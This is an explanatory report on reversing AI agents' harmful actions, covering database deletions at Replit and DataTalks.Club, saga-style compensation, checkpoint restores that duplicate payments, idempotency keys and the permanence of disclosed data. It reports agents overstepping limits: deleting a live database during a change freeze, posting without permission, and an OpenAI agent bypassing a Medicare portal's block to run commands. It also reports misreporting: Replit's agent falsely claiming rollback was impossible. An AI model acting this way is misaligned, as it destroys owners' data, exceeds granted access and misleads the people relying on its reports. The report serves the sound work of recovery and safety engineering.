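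### Replit and the false statement about rollback

In July 2025 Replit's AI agent deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin had been building with it for about nine days. Fortune reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze Lemkin had declared on all changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

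Lemkin asked the agent whether he could get the data back. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts of 18 July. The agent told him that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that Replit's rollback feature did not support databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

The Stack pointed out that Replit's instructions for new users already explained that a rollback returns the application to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything since, including changes to the database. A checkpoint saves the state of both the project and the agent's progress. Masad attributed the agent's mistake to a lack of access to the right internal documentation. This is plausible, because a language model can give a confident answer about a product even when it has no information about it.

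The false answer did no lasting harm because Lemkin checked it. If he had believed it, he might have started re-entering the records, or built new work on the empty database and lost it in a later rollback. *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, published by Lemkin's company SaaStr, recommends recovery procedures that people have tested independently of an AI system's claims.

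Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Lemkin credits the rollback feature in his post, while Fortune describes him as recovering the data "manually". An article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. All three may describe the same event, with Lemkin starting a rollback that Replit's software carried out. His post is the closest to first-hand evidence.

The rollback may also have erased some of Lemkin's work, because he had spent the day of the deletion rewriting the application's main pages. Whether it did depends on when Replit had saved the last checkpoint.

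Replit has since separated the database that its agent uses for development from the production database that a finished application uses. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, rolling back to a checkpoint restores the project's files, the development database and the agent's memory, but not the production database, which has its own point-in-time recovery. The agent's statement, false in July 2025, would be half right today, because a checkpoint rollback would not restore a production database but point-in-time recovery could.

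### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club, wanted to build a new website on the same cloud infrastructure as the club's course platform. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources from a written description. According to Chandler's summary of Grigorev's published account, the agent had created some duplicate resources by mistake, and when it tried to remove them it deleted the platform's entire production database.

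The database ran on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support to get a faster response, and AWS restored the data within 24 hours.

He blamed himself for letting the agent run Terraform's commands, including the one that destroys resources, without reviewing them. He now keeps more backups in more places and tests every day that he can restore from them. He also switched on deletion protection, a setting that makes the cloud service refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the setting off.

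### Comparing the recoveries

In each of these three cases, the person whose data the agent deleted has described what happened. The claim that an agent deleted the lost edit of the Swedish television series comes only from unnamed sources.

| | PocketOS | Lemkin's project on Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent deleted | The live database and, apparently, its backups | The live database | The live database |
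| Where a copy survived | With Railway, probably at another site | In Replit's checkpoints | With AWS |
| Who could restore it | Railway's staff | Lemkin, using the rollback feature | AWS |
| How long it took | About two days | About a day or less | Up to 24 hours after the support upgrade |
| What stayed lost | Possibly the last changes before the deletion | Possibly work done since the checkpoint | No reported loss |

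In each case, the company that ran the service still had a copy that the agent's request did not reach. The owners of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club needed that company's help to recover the data, so their wait depended on how quickly the right employee looked at their request.

The data came back in all three cases, but that does not mean deleted data usually does. A team that restores last night's backup in ten minutes has little reason to write about it. A company that has permanently lost its customers' records may keep quiet, especially if it expects legal claims. The first omission lowers the apparent recovery rate and the second raises it, and nobody has counted either kind of case. Chandler cites a tally by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 698 cases in about six months in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, but the tally covers far more than deletions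 and gives no recovery rate.

Publicity may also have changed the outcome. Bedell told Chandler that Railway resolved the PocketOS case after Crane reached Cooper directly on X. Leib reported that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. A customer with a small audience might have waited longer or, like antjanlaban, received only the standard answer.

Most of the sources had something at stake. Crane wrote as an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers. Railway and Replit were defending products, and Abdelwahab's post recommends Railway's own tools for agents. Lemkin was documenting an experiment for his followers, and The Stack doubted that an application he had built so quickly should be called "production". The most dependable statements are those that count against the speaker, such as Railway's admission that its API deleted volumes with no way to undo it, or Crane's admission,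 quoted by PC Gamer, that his company should not have kept a production key on its computer.

All three agents also deleted an entire database. People notice that quickly, so these cases are a poor guide to recovering from wrong values like those in the invented shop's 4,000 altered rows.

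## Can an agent's actions in outside systems be reversed?

PocketOS, Lemkin and DataTalks.Club got their data back because a service provider still had a copy. Restoring the database won't recover the money from the shop's 40 wrong refunds, which would total £1,200 if each was for £30. The shop can only try to stop payments that are still on their way and ask for the rest back.

### Where local recovery stops

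In a 1981 paper on transactions, the database researcher Jim Gray distinguished changes that a database can undo from what he called real actions, which nobody can undo. For example, after a cash machine pays out notes, the bank's database can cancel the transaction that recorded the withdrawal, but the customer still has the notes.

Researchers who study crash recovery call the same difficulty the output commit problem, which Elnozahy and colleagues covered in a 2002 survey. To recover from a crash, a program returns to a saved state and continues from there. If it sent a payment after saving that state, the bank has a record of the payment but the program no longer does. So before a program sends anything it can't take back, it has to make sure that recovery will never return it to a point before the sending, usually by saving its progress first.

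Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, describe how restoring an agent returns the parts covered by the checkpoint to their earlier state but leaves the outside world as it is. If the shop restores its agent at noon from a checkpoint made at 09:55, the agent has its notes from 09:55 but must deal with the payments as they stand at noon.

Some outside actions are easier to offset than others. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

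| Class | What is possible afterwards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing needs undoing, because the action changed nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | An exact opposite exists | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | A second action makes the result acceptable | Sending a correction after an e-mail, cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | A settled payment, deleted data with no backup |

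The paper argues that a more capable model doesn't make actions in the last two classes easier to undo, because it can't unsend a delivered e-mail either. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so it clarifies the problem more than it adds a new finding. Developers therefore have to improve the tools, for example by asking a provider to support cancellation requests.

The classes are less fixed than they appear in the table. A shop may be able to cancel a refund easily while the payment provider is still holding it, but may need the customer's consent an hour later. Undoing even a "reversible" action depends on what others have done since, as with Waghmare and Sufi's deleted table.

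### Undoing a series of steps

Agents often carry out one job across several companies' systems. In principle, these systems could commit together, each holding its change until all agree. But *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) points out that such protocols need a lot of coordination and can leave participants blocked while the outcome is uncertain. A payment provider is also unlikely to hold its records open for a shop's agent.

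Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an alternative in 1987, which they called a saga. It divides a long job into steps T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>n</sub>, and each step commits on its own. Each has a compensation, C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub>, …, C<sub>n</sub>, that offsets it. If every step succeeds, the saga is simply T<sub>1</sub> to T<sub>n</sub>. If step T<sub>j</sub> fails, the program runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

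T<sub>1</sub>, …, T<sub>j−1</sub>, C<sub>j−1</sub>, …, C<sub>1</sub>

Suppose the shop handles a returned kettle in four steps:

1. T<sub>1</sub> opens a return record.
2. T<sub>2</sub> books a courier to collect the kettle.
3. T<sub>3</sub> refunds £30.
4. T<sub>4</sub> adds the kettle to the stock count.

If T<sub>4</sub> fails, the program reclaims the £30 (C<sub>3</sub>), cancels the courier (C<sub>2</sub>) and closes the return record as cancelled (C<sub>1</sub>). It works in reverse order because later steps often use the results of earlier ones. Reclaiming the money requires the payment reference in the return record, so the record has to stay open until the money is reclaimed.

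A saga gives weaker protection than a single database transaction, because everyone can see each step as soon as it finishes. For example, the customer may spend the £30 before the program tries to reclaim it.

To use this scheme, the shop also has to know which steps have completed. If the connection breaks during T<sub>3</sub>, the shop can't tell whether the refund went through. A program that treats T<sub>3</sub> as failed will start the rollback with C<sub>2</sub> and may leave the refund in place.

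#### When a compensation fails

A compensation can also fail. For example, the customer's card may have expired by the time the shop tries to charge it. The program can try again, but only if a repeated attempt can't charge the customer twice. It can also use a substitute, such as an invoice. If neither works, it should stop and give a person a list of the actions it has and has not compensated.

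Skipping the failed compensation would be worse than stopping. If the program fails to reclaim the £30 but goes on to cancel the return record, the shop's records will show no return while the customer still has the money.

A saga normally starts compensating when a step fails, but the payment provider accepted all 40 of the agent's refunds. Staff therefore have to identify the wrong refunds and start the compensation by hand, after customers have had up to 90 minutes to receive the money.

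### What remains after the refunds

Suppose that by noon the provider has not yet paid out 10 of the 40 refunds and can cancel them. The other 30 have reached the customers, so the shop writes to them and asks for the money back. The result might be:

| Outcome | Refunds | Amount | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider cancels the refund | 10 | £300 | A cancelled refund in its records, and perhaps a confused customer who had already received a notice |
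| The customer pays again | 22 | £660 | A refund and a new payment in the accounts, and a second card fee |
| The customer does not reply | 5 | £150 | An unpaid debt |
| The customer refuses | 3 | £90 | A loss or a dispute |

If each new payment costs the shop 50p in fees, recovering the £660 costs £11. With the £240 still missing, the shop is £251 worse off, before staff time. The 22 customers who paid have the right balance again, but their statements show two extra transactions and they had to do some work for the shop. A message asking people to pay back a refund also looks a lot like fraud, so some will sensibly ignore it.

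The shop also has to reconcile its records with the payment provider's. If it restores its order database to its state just before 10:00, the 40 orders will appear as paid and never refunded, while the payment provider's records will still show the refunds. Someone in the returns department could then refund an order a second time.

Staff should therefore use the provider's list of payments to record the 40 refunds in the repaired database, then record each cancellation or new payment as a separate event. The shop wants to remove the agent's changes to orders, but it has to keep a record of the refunds because the money did move.

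### Sagas and undo for AI agents

Chang and Geng's SagaLLM applies sagas to jobs that several agents carry out together. For each step, the system saves the inputs, the outputs, the agent's reasoning, the compensation and whatever is needed to carry it out. It also records how the steps depend on each other and under what conditions, so after a failure it can work out which steps to compensate. Separate agents check for mistakes, because Chang and Geng do not trust a model to check its own work.

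Chang and Geng's main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings: a flight out, a hotel, a train, a second hotel and a flight home. If the flight home is unavailable, the system can cancel the earlier bookings and plan again. The traveller may lose money, because the system cancels flights "with applicable fees" and the hotel and railway apply their own policies. Chang and Geng still describe this kind of compensation as a return to the original state.

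They tested the system in March 2025 on four planning problems, alongside four language models working alone. In one problem, a family has to be home for dinner at six and somebody has to watch the oven, but then one flight lands three hours late. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive, cut short the cooking of the side dishes and moved dinner to 6:30. OpenAI's o1 kept to the stated constraints but added half an hour to a journey in case of traffic.

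SagaLLM keeps each person's position and constraints in storage outside the model. When the plan changes, it returns everyone to their last saved state, cancels the entries that no longer fit and schedules them again. Chang and Geng report that the system made plans significantly more consistent. In the dinner problem, however, compensation only meant removing entries from a schedule, and no airline or hotel had to agree. The test is evidence that storing constraints separately helps with planning, but it doesn't show that an agent can reverse a booking. The models are also old by now, so their mistakes are weak evidence about current ones.

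*STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) describes a system of agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. The system's safety rule, transactional no-regression, is meant to stop a failed repair from leaving the service worse than before, so that the agents can try something else. On two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the system repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, treats the rule as a form of rollback and notes that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

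It is reasonable to assume that STRATUS's actions can be undone, because a cloud operator controls most of the settings that a repair would change. If an agent moves a program to the wrong server, the operator can move it back, but can't undo the failed requests that customers experienced in the meantime. The shop has no such control over its customers' banks.

Zhai and colleagues tested compensation more directly, with agents whose users changed their minds halfway through a task. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, goes back to just before it, compensates for what followed and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the results were about as good as those from starting again, and the method wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. But the tools were simulated, so an airline, for example, would refuse a cancellation only if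 somebody had programmed it to. The researchers had also labelled each tool with its class.

These results provide little evidence about whether a real action has a working compensation, so a developer has to check for each tool. The provider might not allow cancellations, the cancellation deadline might have passed, or a third person might have to agree. The agent may also lack the necessary permissions. A support agent that can issue refunds shouldn't normally be able to charge customers' cards, so someone else would have to reclaim the £1,200.

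### What a restored agent forgets

Developers often build an agent as a workflow graph. Each node does one job, such as asking the model for a decision or calling a tool, and the edges determine which node comes next. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building these graphs, saves a checkpoint each time a round of nodes finishes, so a long task can resume after a crash or an overnight wait for a person's approval.

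Wu and colleagues examined 12 checkpoint systems and found that they save different things. LangGraph and CrewAI save the framework's own records, such as messages, results and pending steps. Cline, a coding agent, and Hermes, a general-purpose agent, save mainly the project's files. E2B, which provides isolated computers for agents, saves the whole machine, including the memory of running programs. None of these checkpoints includes the records held by an outside payment provider.

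Some systems can restore an agent's files and its task history separately. Cline, for example, lets its user restore either or both. If the user restores only the files, the agent may treat a file as checked when it has gone back to an unchecked version. Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems and found that recovery failures were common, though the kind of failure varied with what each system saved.

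An agent restored from a checkpoint may make the same payment twice. If it saves a checkpoint, issues a refund and then crashes, the restored agent will still have the refund on its to-do list and no record of having issued it. A conventional program would normally resend exactly the same request, which the provider could recognise as a repeat. But an agent has the model write the request again, and the model may choose a new reference number, so the provider may not recognise the repeat. Even when the model is set to give the same output every time, small rounding differences in the hardware can change it.

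*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoint restores using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the open model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. All 10 runs restored from a checkpoint produced a duplicate payment. None of the 10 runs without a restore did, so the restore caused the duplicates.

This was a small test with one model, and the researchers deliberately placed the checkpoint just before the payment. It shows that a duplicate payment can be close to certain under those conditions, but not how often ordinary crashes cause one. The researchers also examined 12 agent frameworks and found user reports or documentation of related problems in all of them, including repeated e-mails and charges. None guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

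For the shop, restoring the agent to its 09:55 checkpoint and letting it run could double the damage. If it makes the same decisions again, it could issue another 40 refunds, bringing the total to £2,400, and resend the 300 e-mails.

Restoring an agent can bring back a one-time approval in the same way, even though the agent has already used it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

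Restoring an agent's earlier state may not fix the original problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. A language model judged that returning the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The model rated its confidence as only medium for more than half of the runs.

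Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to ask a colleague a question in the company chat. Instead, it renamed its own account to the colleague's name, sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Restoring the agent would not have undone the renaming or the message, the only two of its 98 actions that changed anything outside the agent.

An agent can keep some memory of a failed attempt if the memory is stored separately from the checkpoint. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to help the next attempt avoid the same mistake, and reports average success rates up to 6.57 percentage points higher. The method assumes that the environment is restored together with the agent, so it treats observations from the abandoned attempt as history that the agent has to check again. But a refund issued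 during that attempt still stands after the restore, and the agent needs to know that it is still in effect.

### How five frameworks resume

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) measured what five frameworks do when a program stops and then continues. Most of the tests used fixed scripts instead of a language model, so a change in a model's output could not explain a repeated action in those tests. In the tests with real crashes, a separate record counted how often each effect occurred.

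| Framework | Documented behaviour | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Does not rerun completed steps | Correct after a pause for a person; repeated a completed step after a crash |
| CrewAI | Resumes without rerunning completed work | Repeated completed steps |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | May rerun the work that precedes a wait | As documented |
| pydantic-graph | No comparable statement | Could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
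| AutoGen AgentChat | No comparable statement | Rejected altered saved state with an error |

In the LangGraph crash test, Khan stopped the program just after it had saved the result of a completed step. When the program resumed, it ran the step again, so the step's effect happened twice. If the step were a refund, the customer would be paid twice, receiving £60 in total. A framework like pydantic-graph, which cannot resume after such a crash, avoids the second payment but never finishes the job.

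Wu and colleagues describe CrewAI as resuming without repeating completed tasks. This matches CrewAI's documentation but contradicts Khan's measurements, which are the better guide, at least for the version and features Khan tested.

LangGraph also mishandled human approvals. When Khan gave it two different answers to the same saved question, it acted on the first answer both times. If a manager approved a refund, then went back to that point and declined it, the program would still act as if she had approved. When several processes resumed the same approval at once, each could carry out the approved action. Every process did so in 36 of 40 test conditions, and in all 10 trials with two processes on separate machines. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in shared storage before acting, so that only one continues.

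These tests show what particular versions can do, but they don't measure how often users encounter the same behavior. Khan is an independent researcher whose code was not yet public, so others will need to repeat the measurements.

Khan also proves that a framework can't always distinguish a duplicate message from a new request. Suppose the same approval message arrives twice. The network may have delivered it twice by accident, in which case the program should ignore the second copy, or the manager may want the action done again. If nothing distinguishes the two cases, the program has to respond the same way in both, and it will be wrong in one of them. Choosing at random still gives the wrong response at least half the time in one of the cases. The message therefore needs a label that identifies it as a duplicate or a new request.

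### Preventing a second refund

An idempotency key is such a label. It is an identifier that the caller attaches to a request, so that the provider can recognise a repeat and return the first result instead of acting again. It works best together with a durable log, which the shop stores outside the agent's checkpoints. The program around the model then handles each refund like this:

1. It assigns a key and writes it to the log with the order number, the amount and the recipient.
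2. It sends the request to the payment provider with the key attached.
3. It saves the provider's reply in the log.
4. After a restore, it checks the log before it sends anything.

The program writes to the log before it sends the request, because a crash between the two steps would otherwise leave the shop with no record of the refund. With this order, the worst result of such a crash is an unnecessary check later.

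After a restore, the log can contain three things:

| What the log contains | What the program does |
|---|---|
| No entry for this refund | Treats it as new and starts at the first step |
| An entry with a reply | Gives the saved reply to the agent and sends nothing |
| An entry without a reply | Asks the provider whether the refund went through |

If the provider's reply was saved, the agent can carry on as if it had just made the refund. Recovery is harder when an entry has no reply, because the provider may have paid the customer before the connection broke. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 36 workflows and 36 kinds of fault, uses this situation to show the weakness of simple retries. A standard retry loop resends the request without knowing whether the first one worked, and charges the account twice.

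If the provider confirms the refund, the program saves that answer and continues. If the provider has no record of it, the program can send the request again with the same key, which is safe even if the first request is only delayed. If the provider can't give a clear answer, the program should stop and let a person investigate.

#### Choosing the key

It is safer for the surrounding program, rather than the model, to build the key from facts that stay the same, such as the order and return numbers. Wang and colleagues warn that a key derived from the original request may not match the request that the model writes after a restore. The order number alone wouldn't be enough, because a customer might return two items from one order at different times. The provider would treat the second refund as a repeat and not pay it.

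In a fixed workflow, the program can identify which refund it is handling. This is harder when the agent freely decides what to do next. Zheng and colleagues propose that a second language model compare each new request with the log. It would check the amount and the recipient and ignore details that normally change, such as the time. If the new request means the same thing as a logged one, the system returns the recorded reply to the agent. Otherwise, it blocks the request until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of work.

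The researchers have not yet tested this remedy, and the model that compares requests could make mistakes, because two genuine £30 refunds to the same customer look much like one refund sent twice. The customer loses £30 if the model mistakes a second genuine refund for a duplicate, and the shop loses £30 if the model mistakes a duplicate for a new request.

If the provider deletes keys after a while, it will treat a late repeat as a new request. If it doesn't support keys at all, the shop has to search the list of recent refunds before each retry. Keys also wouldn't have prevented the original incident, because the agent's 40 wrong refunds were all different, so each would have had its own key and gone through.

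### How much research covers rollback

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. It found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of them (about 6%), while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. None reported how often recovery succeeded after stored information had been corrupted, or how many resources it used.

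Ding and colleagues did not sample the literature at random. They began with 97 surveys and closely related works, followed citations in both directions, and then searched four collections of papers in repeated rounds. Most of the material dates from January 2023 to June 2026, with some older foundational work. They expected to find little on subjects such as rollback, deletion and authority, so they added 171 works in rounds aimed at those subjects. The small number is therefore unlikely to result from a failure to look for rollback.

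The sample includes benchmarks for long documents and studies of human memory, which have no reason to offer rollback, so the 6% is not the share of agents that can undo their actions. The count is also approximate. When two coders independently labelled 236 of the works, at least one of them marked 19 as involving rollback, but both marked only 11.

The 27 works cover three abilities: restoring an agent's stored information, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an effect outside the system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues did not count these separately, but they write that undoing outside effects is rarer than the total of 27 suggests.

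## Why does disclosed information stay disclosed, and who must be told?

When a customer pays back a mistaken £30 refund, the shop has the money again and the customer no longer does. Information can't be returned this way, because sharing it makes a copy. A customer who sends back an e-mail containing someone else's address still knows the address.

To undo a disclosure, the shop would have to find every copy, get each holder to delete it and make everyone who had read it forget it. Usually it can't even find every copy. A tracking image may show that someone opened an e-mail, but not who else read it or whether anyone saved it. Deleting the original doesn't delete the other copies. Compensation, such as paying for fraud monitoring, may offset some of the harm, but the recipient still knows the information.

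### Where one e-mail goes

Suppose one of the shop's 300 e-mails went to a customer called Ben but described an order placed by another customer, Anna. It contained her name and address, the fact that she had bought a blood glucose meter, and a link that opens her order page without a password. By 11:30 there could be copies in all of these places:

| Copy | Can the shop get it deleted? | What can the shop verify? |
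|---|---|---|
| The shop's sent mail and its e-mail service's logs | Yes, though the service may keep logs for a fixed time | Its own mailbox, but not the service's logs |
| Ben's inbox, phone and laptop | Only if Ben agrees | Nothing beyond Ben's word |
| His mail provider's search index and backups | Not directly; they normally expire some time after Ben deletes the message | Nothing |
| Anything Ben forwarded, printed or photographed | Only if Ben says who has it | Nothing |
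| The model provider's logs | Depends on the contract | A written statement from the provider |
| The agent's memory and summaries | Yes, if staff can find them | A search, which may miss reworded text |
| The shop's own backups | Usually by letting them expire | The dates of the backups |

E-mail servers store a message and pass it on, so the sender loses control of it once another organisation's server accepts it. Outlook's recall command, for example, works only for recipients in the sender's own organisation. Ben's mail provider then indexes the message so that he can search it, and copies his mailbox into its backups. Providers rarely edit a backup to remove a single message.

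Ben may also have an AI agent that reads his messages. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) quotes a Meta employee who was surprised when Muse, the company's personal agent, reminded her to answer a message on the encrypted service Signal. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones. An agent with this permission could copy the first lines of the shop's e-mail before Ben opened it.

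The model provider received Anna's details twice, first in the database result the agent fetched and then in the e-mail the model wrote. This need not count as disclosure if the provider handles the data for the shop under a contract. But it creates another copy, which the provider may be unable to delete when the shop asks. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times.

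The law gives the shop little power over Ben. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets Anna ask an organisation to erase her data in many circumstances, but it doesn't apply to what a private person does with data for purely personal purposes. The shop can ask Ben to delete the message, and a court might order him to keep it confidential, but nobody is likely to inspect his phone to check that he complied.

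If each e-mail produced eight copies, and the shop had a 95% chance of removing each one independently, it would remove all eight for only 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%, of the e-mails. At least one copy of roughly 100 of the 300 e-mails would still exist.

Some copies end up in places nobody would think to check. Meta's Muse let users share a conversation through a link, and each web address began with the conversation's title. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) reports that commercial services that record domain lookups logged the full address whenever someone opened a shared page. The security firm Claroc searched these records and found more than 6,800 links. It opened a few hundred, including a workplace's holiday calendar and a candidate's notes for a confidential job call. Claroc found no evidence of misuse, and Meta paused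 the feature, but the pause doesn't remove the titles from the lookup services' records.

### What remains in the agent's memory

The shop controls its agent's memory, so it should be able to delete Anna's details there. It has a strong reason to do so, because the agent could otherwise disclose them again.

Deleting one entry from an agent's memory may not remove the information. Ding and colleagues treat deletion as a change to what the agent can retrieve, rather than an erasure of the data. They warn that a deleted record can survive in material the system derived from it.

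Suppose the agent saved a note saying that Anna of 12 Mill Lane was still waiting for her glucose meter. Overnight, another program condensed the week's notes into a summary, which mentions a diabetic customer in Mill Lane with a late parcel. If staff delete the note, the summary stays. A search for "Anna" won't find the summary, but her neighbours could easily identify her from it.

Many agents also store each note as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text and helps the agent find similar notes. Although people can't read an embedding directly, Morris and colleagues showed in 2023 that they could reconstruct 92% of short passages exactly from their embeddings. Staff therefore have to delete the embedding as well as the note.

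As with the inferred household links in the shop's graph, this is much easier with provenance, meaning a record of the notes behind each summary. A program can then delete everything derived from the note about Anna and rebuild the summaries without it. Without these records, the safest option is to save a protected copy of the agent's memory for the investigation, then discard everything the agent has added to it since the incident began.

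The shop can test its deletion procedure in advance with an invented customer. Staff enter her details, let the agent use them, run the procedure, and then search the memory and question the agent about her. If her details turn up, the procedure has failed. Not finding them is weaker evidence that it works, because the agent may not have retrieved them that time.

Restoring a backup can also undo a deletion. When the shop restores one made before it deleted Anna's note, the note comes back. Staff need a list of deleted records, identified by number rather than by their contents, so that they can delete them again after each restore.

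None of this removes information from a model that the provider has trained on the shop's conversations. A trained model has no single record to delete, and it is hard to prove that it no longer contains a particular fact.

### Secrets that can be replaced

The link to Anna's order page is easier to deal with. The shop can stop its website from accepting the link, which makes every copy useless, including those it will never find. Passwords and tokens can be cancelled the same way, because they are useful only while a service accepts them. The shop still has to check what anyone did with the link while it worked. The owner of a leaked password also has to change it on any other site where she used it.

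Anna can't replace her medical history after it is disclosed. Her purchase suggests that someone in her household has diabetes, and this will be just as true in ten years. She could change her address by moving, but that isn't a practical remedy. The shop can only try to limit how such facts are used, for example by warning Anna that a caller who knows what she ordered may not be from the shop.

Owners often fail to revoke even the secrets they could replace. The security company GitGuardian searches public code for leaked credentials and tests whether they work. In GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of the credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked a year later. GitGuardian also gives figures for later years:

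| Year in which GitGuardian found the credential | Still valid | No longer valid |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% | 36% |
| 2023 | 66% | 34% |
| 2024 | 70% | 30% |
| 2025 | 77% | 23% |

The differences between the years are small. If owners behaved similarly in each year, most of those who revoke a credential do so fairly soon, and most of the others never do. GitGuardian says teams leave credentials active because they are afraid of breaking a live service that depends on them.

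GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing leaked secrets, so it benefits from alarming figures. It also concedes that many working credentials give access to little of value, and an owner may reasonably leave some of those alone. The figures cover only credentials that can be tested, and GitGuardian (2026) reports that about 46% of critical secrets have no validation mechanism from the vendor. The figures don't separate out leaks by agents, but strangers can use a token that an agent has pasted into a public file just as they can use any other leaked token.

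### Exposures at Meta

The clearest confirmed case of an agent contributing to an exposure of personal data happened inside Meta in March 2026. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, which relies on reporting by The Information, describes how it happened:

1. An employee posted a technical question in an internal forum.
2. An engineer used an agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer without the engineer's permission.
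3. Another employee followed the advice.
4. For nearly two hours, employees could reach sensitive company and user data that they had no right to see.

Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that the company confirmed the incident but told The Guardian that "no user data was mishandled". A person made the change that exposed the data, so limiting the agent's own access would not have prevented the incident.

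Meta could revoke the access, and it found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. The strength of that finding depends on whether the systems logged every read. Everyone who gained access was an employee, so Meta could also find and question them, which the shop can't do with whoever has read its e-mails.

More recent reports about Muse are harder to assess. Reuters reviewed internal posts in which Meta employees described receiving messages apparently meant for other people. One man asked only for fishing weather and tides, but Muse also gave him balances for accounts at Capital One and Charles Schwab. He had never shared his bank details with Muse and feared that the accounts were someone else's.

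The balances may have belonged to another user, or the model may have invented them, as Reuters reports Muse also did with information about purchases. The man can't tell which from the message alone. This remains a possible disclosure until Meta checks whether data from another account reached his conversation.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, learned of the breach almost three months later. In late November the government released nearly 100 pages of e-mails and text messages, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened.

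| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally. |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia. |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the e-mail in a daily check. |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability. |
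| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident. |
| 24 September | The government announces it. |

Most reports give the date of the break-in as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal evaluation. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. When the Medicare portal refused some of its requests, it bypassed the block. OpenAI told Information Age in September that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

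According to the released e-mail, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. It had read parts of the program files and settings, created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information or credentials, deleted anything or kept a way back in. These are OpenAI's findings about its own agent, although Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability.

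If they are right, the disclosure did little harm to any patient. The vulnerability was more urgent, because anyone else who found it could have used it. Services Australia could not repair it until it knew about it.

The public learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and another 29 to report it, and the government took 14 more to announce it. OpenAI said it spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Services Australia then had to validate the vulnerability again, and confirmed it the day after starting. OpenAI's checks may have covered much more than this one portal, but the agency gained little from waiting for them.

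Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised both the delay and the choice of mailbox. The e-mail went unread for 35.5 hours, which a phone call to the agency's security staff would probably have prevented. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had not detected the break-in.

### Whom the law requires an organisation to tell

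Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR deal with notification after a breach of personal data. Australia has its own Notifiable Data Breaches scheme.

| | GDPR | Australia's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Accidental or unlawful loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it | Unauthorised access to personal information, its disclosure, or a loss likely to lead to either, if serious harm to someone is likely |
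| What starts the clock | The organisation becomes aware of the breach | A reasonable suspicion starts the assessment; reasonable grounds to believe that a breach has occurred start the duty to notify |
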